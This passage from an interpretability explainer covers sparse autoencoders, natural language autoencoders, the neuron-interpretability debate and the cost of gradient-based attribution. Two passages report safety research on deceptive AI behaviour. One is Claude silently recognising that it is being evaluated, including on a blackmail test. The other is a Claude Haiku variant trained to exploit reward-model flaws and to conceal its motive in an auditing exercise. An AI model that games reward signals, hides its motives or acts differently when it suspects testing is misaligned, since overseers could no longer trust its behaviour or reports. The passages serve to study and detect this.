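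How much harm this does depends on how often the concepts occur together. If each of the three is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, only about 1% of the inputs that contain any concept contain more than one. If each is present in half of all inputs, the share is 57%. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) builds this into a measure called effective interference, which multiplies the overlap between two directions by the average product of the two concepts' strengths. Here the overlap is always −0.5, but the effective interference is −0.00005 for the rare concepts and −0.125 for the common ones. A network can therefore pack rare concepts together with little interference. A layer with thousands of units also has more room than the two-unit layer here, because it can hold a vast number of directions that are almost at right angles.

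A polysemantic unit does not prove superposition. Rotating AlexNet's fifth layer made its units respond to mixtures of concepts without adding any concepts to the layer. A unit may also seem polysemantic because the observer lacks the right concept. A commenter on *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* jokingly gives the example of someone who has never heard of entropy. This person notices that a quantity sometimes rises when two separate gases mix, cannot see what this has in common with the other times it rises, and concludes that the quantity must be polysemantic.

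### How a sparse autoencoder separates them

If a layer does hold overlapping directions, one could try to learn the directions from a large collection of activations. The standard tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, the dictionary. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, give the usual equations, in which x is the activation vector:

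Encoder: a = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_pre) + b_enc)

Decoder: x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

Loss: |x − x̂|² + λ · (sum of the entries of a)

The encoder turns x into a longer list of numbers, a, with one entry for each feature in the dictionary. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. The decoder multiplies each direction by its entry in a and adds the results. The b terms are learned constants. The first part of the loss measures how far the reconstruction x̂ is from the original. The second part, the sparsity penalty, grows with total feature activation, which pushes most entries to zero. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Top-k SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest entries, setting the rest to zero.

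In *Beyond SAEs*, for example, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) train dictionaries of 3,072 to 12,288 features on activation vectors of 768 numbers, with roughly 32 to 128 features active at a time.

The penalty steers the dictionary towards concepts because it is smallest when a concept is represented by its own direction. Suppose only concept 2 is present in the two-unit layer, so the activation is (−0.5, 0.87). A dictionary that contains d2 needs a single entry of 1, so the penalty is λ. A dictionary made of the units' own axes needs entries of 0.5 and 0.87, so the penalty is 1.37λ. Over millions of activations, such differences favour directions that recur in the data. This argument depends on concepts being straight directions that add up, with few present at once. Some concepts may not fit this description, such as the days of the week, which appear to form a circle in some models.

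In an early demonstration in 2023, researchers decomposed a layer of 512 units in a one-layer language model into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A human rater who did not know which were features and which were units found the features much easier to interpret.

The features an SAE finds are directions without names. To name a feature, a researcher collects the inputs that activate it most and looks for what they share. Language models now do most of this work, and a score measures how well they do it. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus et al., 2026) adapts the procedure to images.

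1. Cut each image into patches and have a model write a caption for every patch.
2. Pick the ten images that activate the feature most. Show a language model the captions and activations for five of them, and ask what the feature responds to.
3. Give a language model that explanation, with captions from the other five images and from five random ones, and ask it to predict the feature's activation on every patch.
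4. Compute the correlation between predicted and real activations.

A high correlation means that the explanation predicts when the feature is active, but it doesn't show that the feature affects the output. Steering tests this by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations while the model runs and observing the output. When Anthropic researchers held a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at a high value in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Results like this show that a direction can influence the output in the way its label suggests. They are weaker evidence about how the model ordinarily works, because strong steering pushes the layer into states that it might never reach without it.

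### Do the features belong to the network?

Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same data with the same settings but different random initial weights, and obtained substantially different dictionaries. If two runs produce different concepts for the same layer, it is hard to say that either has discovered the concepts the layer contains.

Part of the trouble is that no ReLU encoder can read concept 1 correctly in every case in the two-unit layer. The reading should be 1 when concept 1 is present alone and stay 1 when concept 2 or concept 3 is added, so adding d2 or d3 must not change the encoder's weighted sum. But d1, d2 and d3 add up to zero, so adding d1 cannot change the sum either, and the reading would be the same whether or not concept 1 was present. A one-pass encoder will therefore get some readings wrong, and training then adjusts the dictionary to suit those readings.

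Choi and colleagues' method, ConSDL, replaces the encoder with a search. For each activation, it looks for the non-negative entries that minimise the reconstruction error plus the sparsity penalty. When concepts 1 and 2 are present, the search returns 1 − 2λ for each of them and 0 for concept 3. At λ = 0.1, each present concept gets 0.8, which is much closer to the true value of 1 than 0.5 is. The penalty shrinks each value by 0.2, so ConSDL then refits the non-zero entries without the penalty, which restores them to 1. Another term in the loss discourages near-identical directions from being active together.

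The researchers first tried this on artificial activations made from directions they had chosen. With 3,072 true directions, all equally common, a top-k SAE's dictionary had an average similarity of 0.98 to the true one, but with about 12,000 the similarity fell to 0.18. ConSDL recovered the directions almost perfectly in all 16 artificial settings.

The correct features of a real network aren't known, so the researchers measured agreement between runs from different random starts, using two vision models and two small language models. Average similarity between matched directions was 0.84, which is 17.6% higher than the average of six SAE types but only 1.9% higher than the best of them. Agreement about how strongly each feature is active improved more, by 35.9% over the average and 13.3% over the best. Other proposals get more consistent dictionaries by keeping the directions close to the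 activation data or by regulating the angles between them. ConSDL takes more computation to train, and nobody has shown that its advantage holds for models with billions of parameters.

Agreement between runs is useful evidence, but a method could also return the same arbitrary dictionary every time. In the artificial tests, consistent dictionaries did tend to be the correct ones, with a correlation of 0.90. Two dictionaries can also differ without either being invented, because they may group the same content differently. In one ConSDL comparison, a single SAE feature for beer bottles corresponded to several finer features, including bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses.

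In a stricter test, researchers trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing. They found that the usual overall scores often failed to show whether an SAE had captured learned computation. One possible explanation is that text already contains sparse, recurring patterns, which random layers pass along. An SAE could then find a distinct feature for Hebrew text because Hebrew looks different from English, regardless of what the network does with it. Some features of trained models clearly did come from learned computation, so the result casts more doubt on the scores than on SAE features in general.

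Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, reverse this check by keeping the trained network and using an SAE with random weights. In photographs that people have labelled with attributes, they look for the group of SAE features whose combined activity best matches each label. A bigger dictionary makes a chance match more likely, so they subtract the score the random SAE gets from the same procedure. They also construct pairs of images that differ in one attribute, such as whether a bird's belly is plain or striped, and check whether the matched features switch on or off accordingly. Of the measures they tried, only these two reliably distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones.

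Making the dictionary larger improved the match with the labels but tended to worsen the response to single changes, so Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes. Large dictionaries can perform badly partly because of the sparsity penalty. A photograph of a poodle could activate both a "dog" feature and a "poodle" feature, but the penalty is lower if "poodle" covers both. The "dog" feature then fails to activate for poodles, which researchers call absorption, and someone who relies on its label will miss them.

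Human labels are a limited standard, since a feature may track something real that nobody labelled, but the alternatives disagree with one another. Chiaburu and colleagues compared the common measures for vision SAEs, including reconstruction quality, sparsity and the similarity of the images that activate a feature. The measures did not correlate with each other or with the explanation score described above, which the researchers had checked in a user study. An SAE can therefore score well on one measure and poorly on another, and published claims that features are "interpretable" depend on which measure the researchers chose.

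### DeepMind's change of direction

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had invested heavily in SAEs before it tested them on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. In March 2025 it reported that classifiers built from SAE features did worse than ordinary linear probes on prompts unlike the training examples, and it made SAE research a lower priority. AxBench, a steering benchmark listed by Neuronpedia (2026), reports in its title that "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders".

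The team now recommends what Nanda, Smith and colleagues call method minimalism, in which researchers choose a measurable task, try prompting, steering, probing and reading the chain of thought, and develop something more complex only if those fail. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, supports this with an example from Anthropic, where simple steering worked better than complex methods for studying how far Claude Sonnet recognised that it was being tested. Nanda also told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", and Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, reports that Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead.

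Defenders of SAEs can fairly reply that these comparisons favour probes. Someone training a probe for harmful intent already has the concept and labelled examples, whereas SAEs are meant for cases where researchers have neither. But SAE researchers still have to show that their features lead to discoveries that simpler methods miss.

One commenter on the DeepMind team's post raises a broader objection, doubting that anyone can say in advance how an important breakthrough will prove useful. The commenter asks readers to imagine demanding that of Newton or Darwin. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* similarly objects that when interpretability has to beat simple baselines, the work that survives is whatever beat them, whether or not it produced understanding. These objections are to how the team picks its projects, and they give no reason to think that the SAE results were wrong.

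### Describing activations in words

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, published in May 2026, also reconstruct activations, but they use ordinary text instead of a dictionary. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, describes an activation, and another copy, the reconstructor, rebuilds the activation from that description alone. A good reconstruction therefore means that the description carried most of the information.

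Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the verbalizer a fixed prompt with the activation in place of one word. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from, and uses a simple learned formula to convert its final activation into a guess at the original activation. At first the verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a word, so the researchers first train both parts on another Claude model's summaries of text snippets.

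Joint training then repeats three steps. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation. The reconstructor turns each description into a guess at the activation and adjusts its weights to reduce the squared error. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer more for descriptions that lead to lower error, which makes such descriptions more likely. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing from drifting too far from how it wrote at the start.

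The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

Guessing the average activation every time would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. Training on summaries gives a score of about 0.3 to 0.4, and joint training raises this to between 0.6 and 0.8.

Because training does not directly reward faithful descriptions, the two parts could develop a private code in which, say, paragraph order carries information. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to come from the words' meaning. The descriptions also became more informative in five tests where the researchers knew what the activation should contain, though some gains were small. In a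 classification test on Claude Opus 4.6, accuracy rose from 83% to 86%.

Descriptions still contain many false statements about the text the model was reading, and training does not make these rarer. The false statements tend to fit the text's theme but get details wrong. For instance, a passage about Korean historical records produced a description that named a chronicle the passage did not mention. Claims that recur at several neighbouring words are more likely to be true, so the researchers look for themes and repeated claims.

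Errors of that kind are easy to catch by checking the text. Claims about what the model is thinking are more interesting but can't be checked directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues look for their consequences. When Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme for "grab it", the description at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model with the difference between the results. This worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker well before it switched languages. This led the researchers to search the training data, where they found faulty examples that paired translated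 prompts with untranslated answers. I find this case the most persuasive because the evidence came from outside the model.

The same approach supports the finding that Claude can recognise a test without mentioning it. The researchers took descriptions at 50 random points in each transcript and counted the transcript as "aware" if any of them referred to an evaluation. Among ordinary coding sessions, 2 of 50 counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. Rewriting the test prompts to look more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged. The rates can be compared between tests, but they do not measure how strongly the model suspects it is being tested. On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the method detected less awareness than the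 model had openly expressed, partly because 50 points cover little of a long answer.

An auditing exercise compared the new method with SAEs. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scores its answers, such as higher scores for recipes with chocolate, and to hide that it was doing so. AI agents then had to work out the cause of its odd behaviour. Agents that could talk to the model and read the new method's descriptions succeeded in some runs without seeing any training data. SAEs did not reliably help, because they had features for individual quirks, including chocolate in recipes, but none for the hidden motive behind them. The SAE result agrees with DeepMind's experience, but the choice of layer mattered in this comparison, because the new method's descriptions from a later layer also omitted the motive.

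The main worry is that the verbalizer is itself a capable language model, so it can draw inferences that the original model never drew. A probe or an SAE encoder does little more than compute weighted sums. Nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which sentence in the verbalizer's description. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* concludes that the method fails both as understanding and as a practical tool. The audit is evidence against the claim that it fails in practice. The claim about understanding is harder to answer, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves treat descriptions as a source of hypotheses to confirm by other means. The method is also limited by the compute it needs, since each activation takes about 500 words or word fragments to describe.

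### Was superposition a misreading?

SAEs and natural language autoencoders both replace a layer's own units with something easier to read. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that this replacement is mostly unnecessary, in an essay he labels "a working hypothesis". He had helped make the original case for superposition, and he writes that he and others misread the evidence.

Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog units, and took this as a sign that the network was storing the car there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later unit uses that combination. He says the unit for cats and cars responds to a V shape they share. The last layer of InceptionV1 had almost no interpretable units, but when he retrained the network with newer architectural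 improvements and the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of the units in that layer became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition were at work, the smaller ones would be expected to have more units that mix unrelated concepts. According to Cammarata, their units instead covered broader concepts, such as one unit for all cars where a larger network had several for different kinds.

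For language models, the essay relies on a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. The audit covers the neurons in the model's multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks and counts each neuron's positive and negative sides separately, as two "poles". It estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started put the share of interpretable neurons at about 1.7%. He credits better tools and newer models for the difference. He also thinks that many apparent mixtures are a single concept that has grown. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

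The 90% figure depends a good deal on how one counts, as Cammarata acknowledges. Including weak activations brings in more side topics, and someone has to decide when two topics are related. Counting poles rather than units also changes the result. The two-unit layer above is in superposition by construction, and both units respond to more than one concept, yet three of the four poles respond to exactly one. A layer can therefore have some superposition even if a high share of its poles respond to only one concept.

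A person or a language model can also find a connection between almost any set of examples. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a paper on a Tamil language model, includes a check for this. AI agents labelled 120 neurons from each model without knowing which model they came from. These were mixed with 96 fake neurons, each made of examples from several different real ones, and the agents found no single function for any of the fakes. This makes it less likely that such labels are pure invention, though it does not test Cammarata's audit.

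Other work supports part of the argument. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) looked for small groups of neurons that are necessary and sufficient for a behaviour in Llama-3.1-8B. One group of six is involved in predicting what follows in contexts with the article "an". Removing these six neurons changed the model's predictions greatly, with a median KL divergence of 4.99, where 0 means no change. Removing all the other MLP neurons in the same six layers instead, except four that are always active, gave a median of only 0.053.

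*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, quotes mixed reactions from other researchers. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda finds the work interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the overall outlook. Cammarata says that some readers have taken his claims too far, and that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

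The most detailed reply addresses that last question. Cammarata's colleague Curt Tigges and coauthors had followed the essay with a technical paper, whose figures for how few neurons a model needs at a time all come from one model. That model splits its work among many small sub-networks called experts. Keeping only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts raised its prediction error by just 2.9%. The reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each word or word fragment fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

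This is compatible with the claim that most neurons have one job, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately, but it limits how much that claim would help explain predictions. Even if every neuron had a correct label, explaining one prediction of the largest Gemma 3 model would mean accounting for how hundreds of thousands of neurons work together. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* (2026) announced in November that the site had added 8.6 million neurons from nine models, so outsiders can now examine many of the labels.

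## When is a gradient cheaper than testing the model from outside?

Molnar's second reason for having special methods for neural networks is that a gradient can explain a prediction with less computation than repeatedly testing the model from outside. How much less depends on how many inputs the model has, how many outputs need explaining, and which outside method is used for comparison. The simplest way to compare the amount of computation is to count forward passes, each a run of the model on one input.

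### Counting the runs

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has three numbers per pixel, which makes 150,528 inputs. Someone without access to the model's internals can estimate the gradient by raising each input slightly and recording how the output changes. That takes one run per input and one for the unaltered photograph, or 150,529 forward passes. Backpropagation computes the gradient with one forward and one backward pass.

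Exact Shapley values require far more work because the formula uses the model's output for every subset of the features. With d features there are 2^d subsets, so 10 features have 1,024 and 30 have more than a billion. For 150,528 features, the number of subsets has more than 45,000 digits. Practical methods therefore group the pixels, sample the subsets, or do both.

| Method, for one photograph | Forward passes |
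|---|---|
| Gradient, by nudging each input | 150,529 |
| Exact Shapley values for 50 superpixels | about 1.1 quadrillion |
| Occlusion, 32-pixel square moved one pixel at a time | 37,250 |
| RISE | 4,000 or 8,000 |
| Kernel SHAP for 50 superpixels | 2,148 |
| LIME | 1,000 |
| Occlusion, 32-pixel square moved 32 pixels at a time | 50 |
| Gradient, by backpropagation | 1, plus one backward pass |

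Petsiuk and colleagues chose the RISE counts for two different networks. The LIME count is the default for images in its standard software. For a text or a table row, that software makes 5,000 copies by default. The SHAP software's default is 2,048 runs plus two for each feature.

The methods in the table measure different things, so their run counts are not for the same result. Backpropagation replaces 150,529 runs only when the goal is to compute the gradient. Using it instead of LIME saves about 1,000 runs and gives a different kind of explanation.

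### Why one backward pass is enough

In 1982 the optimisation researcher Phil Wolfe described a "common misconception" that computing a function of n variables and its gradient takes about n + 1 times as much computation as the function alone. He put the usual ratio at 1.5. Griewank quotes this remark in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?* (2012) and calls the result the cheap gradient principle.

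Multiplying four numbers, 2, 3, 4 and 5, shows where the saving comes from. The forward pass computes 2 × 3 = 6, then 6 × 4 = 24, then 24 × 5 = 120. The backward pass starts from the last multiplication:

1. The result changes at rate 24 with the input 5, and at rate 5 with the intermediate value 24.
2. That intermediate value was 6 × 4, so the result changes at rate 5 × 6 = 30 with the input 4, and at rate 5 × 4 = 20 with the intermediate value 6.
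3. The 6 was 2 × 3, so the result changes at rate 20 × 2 = 40 with the input 3, and at rate 20 × 3 = 60 with the input 2.

The first step needs no new multiplication and the other two need two each. With 100 numbers instead of four, the forward pass takes 99 multiplications and the backward pass 196. Calculating each of the 100 rates separately, as the product of the other 99 numbers, would take 9,800. The backward pass needs fewer because it computes each intermediate rate once and reuses it for everything further back.

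The same reasoning applies to any calculation made of simple operations. Each operation has only one or two inputs, and the backward pass does a small, fixed amount of work for each of them. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues, 2026) states as a theorem that if a program computes a function in T operations, then C·T operations are enough to compute the function and its whole gradient. The constant C depends on which kinds of operation the program may use, not on the number of inputs.

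The best-known value of the constant is 3, from Baur and Strassen's *The Complexity of Partial Derivatives* (1983). That figure excludes additions and multiplications by fixed constants, which make up most of a trained network's arithmetic because its weights are fixed. Counting every operation raises the bound to 4. Their more detailed count shows that computing the gradient along with the output at most doubles the number of multiplications by constants. It also at most doubles the number of additions, apart from one extra addition for each of the other multiplications and divisions, and a layer of weighted sums has none of those.

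For a network, computing the output and its gradient with respect to the inputs takes about twice as much computation as computing the output alone. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 500 units has 500,000 weights, and the forward and backward passes each multiply by every weight once. ReLU adds very little, since the backward pass only keeps a rate or sets it to zero. Training takes more computation because it also needs a rate for every weight.

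Textbook figures vary depending on what is counted. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) gives a constant below 6, typically 2 to 3, while *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) puts it at about 4 to 5. For a photograph the difference hardly matters, because even six forward passes are far fewer than 150,529.

### The cost in memory

The backward pass in the example used the intermediate values 6 and 24, so the forward pass had to store them. A network that only makes predictions can discard each layer's activations once later layers have used them. Backpropagation in its simplest form keeps them all, so its memory use grows with the number of operations.

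Checkpointing reduces the memory a gradient needs by storing the outputs of only some layers and recomputing the rest. A network of 100 layers can store every tenth layer and recompute the layers in between, ten at a time, during the backward pass. This needs memory for about 20 layers instead of 100 and adds roughly one forward pass. Griewank describes schemes for long calculations in which the gradient takes more memory and time than the calculation itself by a factor that grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations.

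For large language models, available memory can determine which methods are possible. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) looks for influential hidden neurons using only forward passes, and estimates that backpropagation needs about three times as much memory. For a model with 72 billion parameters, the paper estimates that its own method needs two graphics processors (GPUs), while integrated gradients, which averages gradients at many points, needs 11 or more.

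That gap depends on the assumption that gradients need 32-bit numbers, whereas forward passes also work with compressed weights. But in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) compressed a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to 4 bits per weight and ran several gradient methods, including integrated gradients, on a single 80-gigabyte GPU. Compression changes the model slightly, so the gradients describe the compressed version.

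### Measured times for images

In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) timed 13 attribution methods on 1,000 photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. They used one GPU and averaged most of the times over eight networks. The table lists nine of the methods, and its last column shows the ratio of each method's time to that of a saliency map, which needs a single gradient.

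| Method | Milliseconds per explanation | Relative to saliency |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 20.9 | 0.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 26.5 | 0.8 |
| Saliency | 31.9 | 1 |
| GradientSHAP | 32.7 | 1.0 |
| VarGrad | 40.4 | 1.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 479.6 | 15 |
| RISE | 669.9 | 21 |
| LIME | 1,488.1 | 47 |
| Occlusion | 11,011.1 | 345 |

The three slowest methods are the three that perturb the input. Occlusion takes 11 seconds for each photograph, so all 1,000 photographs would take about three hours per network. Saliency maps for the same photographs would take about half a minute.

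Small differences in the table mean little. SmoothGrad adds random noise to several copies of the photograph and averages their gradients, so it needs at least as much computation as saliency's single gradient, yet its time is a third lower. VarGrad takes the variance of such gradients instead of the average, and its time is almost twice SmoothGrad's. Nishankar and colleagues do not report the number of noisy copies or explain these differences. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) left SmoothGrad out of its own timing comparison, calling it "extremely slow" because every noisy copy needs a separate pass.

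GPUs are hard to time accurately because the first run often includes one-off preparation, and a program can stop its clock before the GPU has finished. For the timings in *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025), the researchers ran one warm-up image first, made the program wait for the GPU before reading the clock, and gave each perturbation method the largest batch of images that would fit in memory. This procedure measures how many explanations the hardware can produce in a given time, rather than how long a user waits for one.

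Batching probably also explains why RISE takes only 21 times as long as a saliency map, even though it runs the model on thousands of masked images. A GPU can process many masked copies at once, while a single photograph leaves much of it idle. Counting passes therefore overstates the difference in waiting time, though the extra arithmetic still uses energy and occupies the hardware.

Integrated gradients, a path method, loses most of the speed advantage because it computes gradients at a series of points between a baseline and the input. Its running time grows with the number of points. In the table it takes 15 times as long as a saliency map and only 28% less time than RISE. In the paper on entropy-regularized gradients, each point took 1.586 milliseconds on the hardware used there. At that rate, 50 points would take 79 milliseconds and 300 points 476 milliseconds. A variant that blurs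 the image at each point took about six times as long per point.

### A prompt of 1,000 tokens

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It first replaces each token with a list of numbers called an embedding. A word such as "cat" can't be changed by a small amount, so researchers take the gradient with respect to the embeddings and then combine the resulting numbers for each token into one score.

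Computing a gradient takes one forward and one backward pass whatever the prompt's length, though both passes take longer on longer prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, each token's embedding has 4,096 numbers, so a 1,000-token prompt has 4,096,000 inputs. Estimating the gradient by changing each input slightly, one at a time, would take 4,096,001 forward passes. Removing one token at a time is a more natural test from outside and takes 1,001. By default, LIME runs the model 5,000 times for text, and Kernel SHAP would run it 4,048 times for this prompt. Exact Shapley values would require running it on all 2^1000 subsets of the tokens.

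Huang and Chan timed methods for explaining how two language models classified film reviews as positive or negative. The models answered with a single word, so each method had only one output to explain.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, seconds per review | Mistral-7B, seconds per review |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Integrated gradients, 16 points | 6.45 | 9.05 |
| ReAGent | 17.50 | 18.70 |
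| Value Zeroing | 45.20 | 47.80 |

ReAGent is model-agnostic. It replaces words with alternatives suggested by a second, smaller language model and measures how the prediction changes. On Llama it took 28 times as long as saliency, even though Huang and Chan had limited its number of trials to shorten the run. Integrated gradients took about ten times as long as saliency with only 16 points, which brings it much closer to ReAGent's running time.

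The slowest method, Value Zeroing, sets the internal representations of tokens to zero. It uses no gradients and needs many forward passes, so a method that works inside the model can still take a lot of compute.

### When there are many outputs to explain

Backpropagation starts from one output, so the computation it needs grows with the number of outputs. The full table of rates for several outputs is called the Jacobian, and Griewank stresses that there is no cheap Jacobian principle to match the one for gradients. A simple example proves this with a function that multiplies each of n inputs by a constant, adds the results, takes the sine of the sum, and multiplies that by m different constants to produce m outputs. This takes about n + m multiplications. The Jacobian generally contains n × m different numbers, and any method must compute each one. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs,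 the function takes about 2,000 multiplications and the Jacobian takes a million.

Perturbation methods can explain every output from the same set of forward passes, because each pass returns all the outputs. A LIME user who has run 1,000 altered copies of a photograph through a classifier with 1,000 classes has the probability of every class for every copy, and can explain another class by fitting another small linear model. Gradients for all 1,000 classes take 1,000 backward passes, so explaining every class takes a similar amount of computation with either method.

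The same thing happens when a language model writes a long answer. Suppose the 1,000-token prompt gets a 200-token answer, and someone wants a separate explanation for each answer token. Gradients take one forward pass and 200 backward passes. Removing the prompt's tokens one at a time still takes 1,001 forward passes, because each pass over the prompt and the finished answer gives the probability of every answer token. The gap shrinks from about 500-fold to about fivefold.

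Perturbation can take less computation than gradients when there are fewer inputs. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) considers a model that writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning about an image divided into 50 regions. Hiding each region in turn takes 50 forward passes, plus one for the full image, and shows how every region affects every token. The paper counts one forward and one backward pass for the gradient method, but this gives only each region's effect on all 2,000 tokens added together. A separate gradient for each token would take 2,000 backward passes, about 40 times as much work as hiding the regions.

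### When the saving disappears

Gradients also have less of an advantage when a model has few inputs, even if it has only one output. For a table with ten columns, someone who can only run the model can estimate the gradient in 11 runs and compute exact Shapley values from 1,024 subsets of the columns. If each run takes a thousandth of a second and each absent column is set to a single reference value, computing the Shapley values takes about a second. Gradients still require less computation in principle, but few people would choose an explanation method for that reason.

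Similarly, grouping a photograph's pixels into 50 superpixels reduces occlusion to 51 runs, which a GPU can process in one or two batches. The loss of detail is often acceptable because people rarely care about a single pixel, but it matters more to someone who needs pixel-level detail.

Backpropagation also requires access to the model. According to Nielsen, Dera and colleagues in *Robust Explainability* (2021), gradient methods need an input and enough information about the model to run backpropagation, while perturbation methods need only an input and a way of changing it. Many companies offer their models only through an interface that accepts a prompt and returns an answer. Huang and Chan acknowledge that, for this reason, their gradient method is limited to models with open weights.

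An outsider could still estimate the gradient by changing the inputs slightly, but interfaces make this difficult. If an interface rounds probabilities to two decimal places, a small change to a pixel may appear to have no effect even when the gradient is not zero. A larger change can produce a visible effect, but it no longer measures the rate of change at the original input. Interfaces to language models usually accept text and not embeddings, so an outsider can't make small changes at all.

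Even with full access, backpropagation cannot pass through some parts of a system. Gasnikov and colleagues give the examples of a physical measurement and a third-party simulation package, neither of which provides a list of simple operations to work back through. The same problem arises, more familiarly, when an AI agent searches the web. Backpropagation can show how the agent's answer depends on the search results it read, but not how those results depended on the search terms. Removing a word from the user's request and rerunning the whole agent would include both steps, although the agent's behaviour may vary between runs for other reasons.

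The corners in ReLU, where software picks a slope by convention, are a much smaller problem. Later mathematical work has shown that gradients also take little computation for programs with such corners.

Gradients are little help in comparing different kinds of model. Suppose a bank wants to know whether a neural network and a random forest, which averages many decision trees, rely on the same columns of a loan application. The forest's output stays constant until a column's value crosses a threshold and then jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, even for the columns that matter most. The bank needs a method that works on both models, such as Kernel SHAP, which by default runs the model 2,088 times to explain each prediction from 20 columns.

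### A shortcut for decision trees

Random forests have their own efficient method, TreeSHAP, which computes exact Shapley values for decision trees without using gradients. It is efficient because it uses the structure of a tree, in which each question checks one feature and the answers lead to an endpoint, called a leaf, that holds the prediction.

Suppose a decision tree gives a loan applicant a score of 10 if income is above one threshold and debt is below another, and a score of 0 otherwise. The applicant meets both conditions, and an absent feature takes its value from a reference applicant who meets neither. The score is then 10 only when income and debt are both present, so each has a Shapley value of 5. The table also has 28 columns that the tree doesn't use, and each of those gets 0. Calculating these values from the tree requires only the four subsets of income and debt, while a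 method without access to the tree's structure would have to consider more than a billion subsets.

TreeSHAP applies this idea to every leaf. A leaf depends only on the features along the path to it. To calculate the weights in the Shapley formula, the algorithm can group subsets by how many of those features they contain instead of listing them one by one. For a forest, it adds up the results for the separate trees.

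Sarpong and Commey give the computation TreeSHAP needs as proportional to T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L is the number of leaves in each tree and D is the depth (the largest number of questions on any path). For a forest of 100 trees with 64 leaves each and a depth of 6, this product is 100 × 64 × 36 = 230,400. With 30 features, the general formula needs more than a billion runs of the whole forest. The number of features does not appear in TreeSHAP's formula, much as the number of inputs does not appear in the constant for backpropagation.

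Gasnikov and colleagues describe the same pattern in optimisation, the search for the inputs that make a function as small as possible. In that field, a method that can only ask for a function's value and gradient at chosen points counts as working from outside, even though it receives gradients. Mathematicians had proved how many queries any such method must make. Yurii Nesterov and others then found faster methods that are not bound by those limits because they use the function's internal structure.

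Neural networks have no comparable shortcut for computing exact Shapley values, because a hidden unit typically depends on many inputs, and later layers combine such units. Deep SHAP takes about as much computation as a gradient, but it generally gives only approximate Shapley values.

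## How is a gradient turned into an attribution?

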